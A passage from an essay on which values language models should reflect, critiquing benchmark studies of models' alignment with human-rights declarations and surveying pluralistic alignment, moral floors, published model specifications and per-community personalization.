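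Their figures support this only weakly. The gap of 2 to 4 points is between the less WEIRD models and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 is slightly more WEIRD than GPT-4 on these two traits, yet its violation rate is nearly the same as Qwen's on the Universal Declaration and the highest of any model on the ASEAN declaration. Across the five models, the correlation between the "Western" column and the violation rate is −0.59 for the Universal Declaration and +0.58 for the ASEAN one, but five models are too few for either correlation to mean much. The published percentages move in steps of about 0.3 points, which implies roughly 350 answers per model. At that sample size, the difference between Qwen and GPT-4 is about seven answers.

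The judging adds more doubt. All three judges were also among the models being tested. Their verdicts matched human ones for 91% of a random sample of 150 answers, but if about 14% of answers are violations, a judge that never found any would agree with humans on about 86%. Some of the answers counted as violations are also not violations. When GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections, the judges counted this as a violation of political rights, even though it is a claim about what happens in elections and could be true.

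A newer test, *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026), produced a different result. The researchers wrote 1,124 questions covering all 30 articles of the Universal Declaration and put them to four chatbots. Two of the researchers labeled the answers by hand. Fanar, Qatar's national model, contradicted the Declaration in 10.2% of its answers, compared with 11.2% for ChatGPT, 35.8% for Gemini and 42.1% for Grok. Another 12.5% of Fanar's answers were refusals or otherwise impossible to score, and leaving these out raises its rate to 11.7%. The study did not measure how WEIRD the models are, and most of the team work at the university that develops Fanar. Still, ChatGPT and Grok are both American and their rates differ by about 31 points, which suggests that a model's country of origin does little to predict how it handles rights.

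Some of the labels are disputable. Raad and colleagues counted it as a violation when a model agreed that police should patrol some neighborhoods more heavily based on crime statistics. They argue that such patrols produce more arrests, which then seem to confirm the statistics. Many people who support human rights would disagree that this makes the answer a violation.

### Are human rights a neutral standard?

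Results like these bear on which values a model should have only if the charters are a good standard. Gabriel argues that they could be. People can support human rights for different reasons, such as believing that life is sacred or that rights promote welfare. Scholars have also found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. The political philosopher John Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. A model that respected such a consensus would not impose one group's morality on everyone else.

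In 1947, while the United Nations was preparing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the anthropologist Melville Herskovits wrote a statement on human rights for his profession, according to the American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020). He asked how a declaration could apply to all human beings without merely expressing the values of Western Europe and America. The association has since grown more comfortable with the idea of such a declaration. Its members adopted a *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights* (1999) that sets out a basis for the profession's own involvement.

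In *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023), Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, applies the objection to language models. He argues that companies behave like colonial powers when they treat Western ethics as universally correct and leave communities no way to substitute their own. One of his examples is Anthropic's use of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in its constitution for Claude.

This objection is missing the same step as the argument from a skewed rater pool. An idea's Western origin does not show that it is wrong elsewhere, just as wide agreement would not show that it is right. The objection does show that the charters contain disputed moral positions. The Declaration, for example, gives husbands and wives equal rights in marriage, and a developer who adopts it has to defend that position rather than present it as a neutral measurement.

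Rights also conflict with one another, so they do not rank answers on a single scale. Free expression can threaten privacy, and public health can limit free movement. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on scenarios in which a government restricts a right. The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones. A test with more questions about housing and education could therefore rank models differently from one with more about speech and elections. Gabriel notes that rights against interference have wide support but leave many questions unanswered, while rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support.

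Even a fixed text leaves room for interpretation. Raad and colleagues labeled some answers as partly aligned with the Declaration, then gave models the same instructions for judging them. Fanar approved 91% of these answers, while GPT-4o-mini rejected 62%. But Fanar may have been a poor judge, since it also missed most of the clear violations.

### What a model's values should track

The most direct response to a skewed sample is that models should reflect the range of values people hold. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, distinguishes three ways to do this. An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model takes on a particular perspective when asked. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a target population would.

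The best argument for this position is that no other way of settling on one answer is justified. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's claim that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so there are no correct weights for trading them off. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), commercial products nonetheless tend to reward a single coherent set of responses, which removes the disagreement.

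A skewed sample does the most damage on this view, because the sample is supposed to supply the range of answers. But a model that matched the answers of all adults in the job offer example would tell a random 40% of users to follow their ambitions and the rest to put their parents first. Presenting both answers avoids this, but then someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, because a sample can't determine that.

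Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that a faithful sample of the world would contain views that few developers want to transmit. They cite estimates that about 30% of adults think a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly, and that well over two billion adults live in countries where most people reject homosexuality. They propose a minimum standard that no preference can override, which is that a model should be competent within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Beyond that standard, they want models to adapt. They call it "incompetent, not principled" to give career advice that assumes individualism to a user whose culture relies on family in old age.

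Kazeev and Phan respond to the charge that this floor is itself Western by arguing that each part of it can be tested independently of anyone's preferences. Statements can be checked against the facts, and advice can be judged by its outcomes. They say beliefs about gender roles have no such test. This is a good defense of accuracy, but if no outside test applies to gender roles, the floor alone can't exclude sexist views about them. Lawfulness doesn't help much, since hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. Evidence of harm may be enough to rule out advice to hit a child, but ruling out contempt for gay people would require a moral premise such as equal rights, which brings back the dispute about human rights.

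If there is a floor of either kind, the makeup of the rater pool matters only for questions above it. Raters could still pull a model below the floor, but the remedy would be to overrule them rather than to recruit a more representative pool.

Developers could also choose a model's values themselves and publish them, instead of inheriting them from whoever took the annotation work. Kazeev and Phan favor this too, and want developers to publish each version of the floor with reasons, so that people can contest it. They point out that a model "aligned to aggregate preference" is in practice aligned to the preferences of whichever annotators the budget happened to cover. *Positive Alignment* (2026) adds that designers cannot avoid making a moral choice when values fundamentally conflict. OpenAI partly works this way. Altman said in an interview that philosophers and ethicists had informed the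 Model Spec, that he and the board make the final decisions, and that he is the person to hold accountable.

The advantage of writing down a model's values is that critics can dispute them, whereas nobody chose the values that result from who happened to be hired as raters. A published principle can still be wrong, and the model may not follow it. On this view, evidence about the sample helps to check the training. If the raters' preferences moved the model away from its published values, something went wrong in training, even if the raters perfectly represented humanity.

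Written principles, like ratings, can come from a narrow group of people. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 AI ethics documents that converged on five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy. Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented among their sources, and the documents disagreed about what the principles mean. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that a global consensus has real value only if it results from deep and inclusive discussion. Exercises such as Collective Constitutional AI have widened the group of contributors, but so far mostly within one country.

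The remaining proposal is to let one model adapt to each user or community, which seems to remove the need for a single target population. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats this personalization as a form of steerable pluralism. PRISM's simulations give the proposal some support, because part of the harm in them came from a narrow group choosing one model for everybody.

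Varshney develops this idea furthest. He draws on a Hindu distinction between common duties, such as telling the truth, and *viśeṣa-dharma*, the right conduct for a particular person and situation. A doctor can believe in truthfulness and still lie to protect a patient from shock. In his design, communities would express their values in small sets of adjustments to an open model, and a controller would choose among them based on context. These adjustments take far less computation than retraining the model. A health organization in East Africa has already done something simpler by training Llama 2 further on Swahili text and local questions.

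Adapting to a community and adapting to a user can conflict. Varshney wants values to come from the communities a model serves, but he also quotes researchers who want models to learn the values of "specific end-users". If a woman asks whether to give up her career because her husband insists, and her community sides with him, the model can't follow both her values and her community's. Gabriel argues that some practices are oppressive enough to justify limits on the technology, even where those practices have wide local support. Varshney regards arguments for central control as paternalistic. Surveying the community or recruiting more raters would not settle that disagreement.

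A model also needs information about the user to adapt its answers. A model given only the user's country may fall back on stereotypes or hardly adapt at all, as the survey experiments showed. Most users would then still get the default answers, including any skew from training.
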